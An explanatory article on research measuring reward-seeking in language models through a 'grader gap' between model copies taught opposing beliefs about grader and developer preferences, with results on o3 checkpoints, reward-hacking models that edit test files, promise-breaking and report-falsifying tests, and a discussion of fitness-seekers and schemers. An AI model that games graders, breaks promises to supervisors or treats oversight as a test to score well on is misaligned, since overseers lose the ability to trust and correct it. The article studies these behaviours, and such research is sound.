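| | Grader rewards comprehensions, developer wants loops | Grader rewards loops, developer wants comprehensions | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the grader | 100% comprehensions | 0% | +100 points |
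| Always follows the developer | 0% | 100% | −100 points |
| Ignores both and always writes loops | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The grader gap is the difference between the two copies. If *f* is a feature such as comprehensions, ¬*f* is its opposite, and *R* is how often the feature appears when the grader *G* and the other authority *D* have the preferences shown, then

$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

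The gap is a difference in rates, so it can understate a change near 0% or 100%, where there is little room to move. For many comparisons, the researchers convert each rate *R* to log-odds, the logarithm of *R*/(1 − *R*), before subtracting. A rise from 1% to 5% then counts as 1.65, while a rise from 48% to 52% counts as 0.16.

### The grader's influence grows during training

The researchers applied this method to four checkpoints, or saved copies, from different stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run trained only capabilities, not safety, so these were not the models that OpenAI released. The four authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Each checkpoint needed 36 separately trained copies, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three features of programming style and two directions of preference.

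Across 14 coding tests, the average grader gap rose from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whichever of the three other authorities opposed the grader. In each case, the estimated probability of a real increase rounded to 1.000. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less, although the gap between users and European law probably grew (probability 0.98). All of these gaps should have grown as much as the grader gaps if the later checkpoints had simply become more responsive to any preference in the documents.

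The gap between grader and users clearly grew on short Python problems, but it probably shrank on a coding test that included an ethical dilemma.

Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty, because preferences about quotation marks do little harm. In one test, a model could get the access it needed for a coding task only by promising a supervisor never to use a particular editing tool. It then needed that tool to finish the task. Before the test, one copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and a second copy had learned the reverse.

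| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it received any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to deceive. The large change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty, which made the checkpoint keep its promise in most trials even though it had also learned that the leadership wanted the task finished.

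Both copies of the early checkpoint broke the promise less often than before the training. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made both copies more honest, regardless of who was said to prefer honesty. This is another reason to compare two copies rather than measure one copy before and after training. In a second test, where a model could avoid bad consequences only by falsifying a regulatory report, the gap between the two copies was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

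### Checking the measure

Højmark and colleagues checked whether the gap measures what it should by training three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, each version favoured the authority it had learned to please. For the version trained to please the grader, the gap between the grader and users was 81 points. On three other tests, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader, but less than the original model had.

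They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack coding tasks by changing the files that tested their answers. On short Python problems, the average grader gap for comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the reward-hacking version, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently judged that gpt-oss-120b absorbed the training more strongly.

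None of the invented documents mentioned editing test files. If the models had learned only that trick, a belief about which programming style the grader prefers should not have affected them more than before. Training on reward hacking therefore seems to have produced some general reward-seeking in these models. Turner's distinction still matters, because another model could learn to edit test files without learning anything about graders. So a larger gap in a reward-hacking model does not by itself validate the measure. The three models trained to please known authorities provide a better check.

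### What could inflate the gap

A late checkpoint might have a larger gap because it remembers the documents better. When questioned directly, all four checkpoints recalled the grader's preferences almost perfectly, but the later ones mentioned them more often while working. Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis using only answers in which the model correctly recalled a preference in its written reasoning. The average gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each pair involving the grader. But very few of the early checkpoint's answers met this condition, at most 1.1% on each of the ten tests they had added to their original four.

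The models also wrote about the grader's preferences far more than anyone else's. This may be because they care more about the grader, or because programming tasks bring graders to mind. The researchers suggest setting the grader's preferences against Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely associated with programming, but they have not yet done so. Until someone does, the honesty results are more persuasive than the style results, because the honesty tests give the model a supervisor and a broken promise to think about, not just code.

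The method also depends on the model believing what it reads. Stewart Slocum and colleagues found earlier that models apply beliefs taught this way to related tasks and defend them when challenged, and that the models' internal patterns for these beliefs resemble those for true facts. Højmark and colleagues left out two parts of the earlier recipe because they made models less likely to use the new beliefs, but leaving them out also makes it slightly easier for a model questioned about its beliefs to identify the false ones.

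*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* scanned about 80,000 answers and found one in which a model considered that the information it was trained on might be false. The scan covered only written doubts, so it could have missed others. In a forum discussion of the paper, a reader asked whether the method works only because models have not yet learned to distrust their training data. One of the researchers replied that it might fail with more capable models, which could notice that a false claim does not fit with everything else they know. The researcher also thought developers could probably train current models to recognise such claims.

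Another reader found it odd that OpenAI's leadership would have a strict policy on quotation marks. If the late checkpoint found that less believable than a grader having a preference about them, the gap would grow even if the model's motives stayed the same. The researchers asked the early and late checkpoints to rate the documents' realism on a 20-point scale, and the late one's ratings were 0.2 to 0.9 points lower for every authority. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because a model's rating of a document may not reflect how strongly it believes the contents.

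All the evidence for an increase during training comes from one run of one model family, and mostly from short programming tasks. Safety training might restore the leadership's influence, but it probably does not remove the grader's influence entirely, since gpt-oss-120b had already received safety training and had a grader gap of 33 points before anyone taught it to reward-hack.

### Signs of the grader inside the network

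Researchers have also looked for representations of graders in models' internal activity, a method that does not require false beliefs. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, cited by Højmark and colleagues, describes signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, reducing the activity that represents the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

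This shows that the representation affects the model's behaviour, but a model can notice a grader without trying to please it. According to passages from Anthropic's report that a reader quotes in the forum discussion, the changes in behaviour were mostly superficial, affecting habits of style and presentation that graders encourage. Reducing grader awareness did not produce serious misbehaviour.

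### Other things a model could pursue

Even a perfect measure of the grader gap would not show why a model follows the grader. The model might pursue a high score for its own sake, or to keep training from removing its other goals. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, because in both cases the model acts on what it thinks the grader rewards.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, by Alex Mallen, describes a wider family of motives that would do well in training. A fitness-seeker pursues reward or something closely connected with it that helps its way of thinking survive selection. In this context, fitness means influence over how the AI behaves once people are using it. Mallen describes three main kinds:

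| Kind of fitness-seeker | What it pursues |
|---|---|
| Reward-on-the-episode seeker | The reward for the whole current task |
| Return-on-the-action seeker | The return that follows its present action |
| Deployment influence-seeker | Being the one that does the work after training |

The first two can be impossible to distinguish. Language models often receive a single reward at the end of a task. Without discounting, every action then has the same return, which equals the reward for the whole task. The two kinds behave differently if a developer also scores individual actions, because a return-on-the-action seeker would pursue a high score for its current action even if that lowered the scores of earlier ones.

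Mallen does not count a fixed habit of cheating, such as writing expected answers into code, as fitness-seeking. He also distinguishes fitness-seekers from schemers, which behave well in training to gain power for some long-term goal. A schemer has to remember why it is behaving well, and training may not preserve that extra step if it never affects the score. These are idealised cases, and he expects real models to have mixed motives.

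Mallen argues in a later Redwood Research post, *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, that the cheating seen in current models increasingly resembles fitness-seeking. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a similar tendency to appear successful, sometimes at the expense of other aims. Mallen thinks fitness-seekers are generally safer than schemers, because most of them want things that are easy to provide. His main near-term concern is that they would do careful work only where someone could check it. Much AI safety research is hard to check, so a company that relied on fitness-seekers to do it might get work that looked good but wasn't.

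He proposes an "honest test" for finding reward-seekers, in which developers would truthfully offer a model full control of its reward in an isolated system. A model that wanted only reward on the current task should set it to the maximum, even if it knew this might stop the company from using it. A deployment influence-seeker or a schemer should refuse. Refusal would therefore not show that a model is safe, and a company that trained its models to refuse might only replace reward-seekers with influence-seekers.

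Researchers could also adapt the contrastive method to test whether a model wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. They could teach some copies of the model that the developer will delete them as soon as the grader has scored the task, and other copies that the developer will deploy them. In both groups, the grader and the developer would still have opposite preferences. A model that wanted the score for its own sake should follow the grader in both groups, but one that used the score to protect its future influence would have a reason to follow the grader only if it expected to be deployed.

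Both tests work only if the model believes what it learns about its situation, and getting it to do so may become harder. In OpenAI's *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya report that by the end of o3's capabilities training, the model's reasoning about tests and oversight was sometimes extremely elaborate. They could not always tell whether the model thought it was in training. A model that reasons this way might treat a truthful offer of unlimited reward as another test and look for the answer that would score best.
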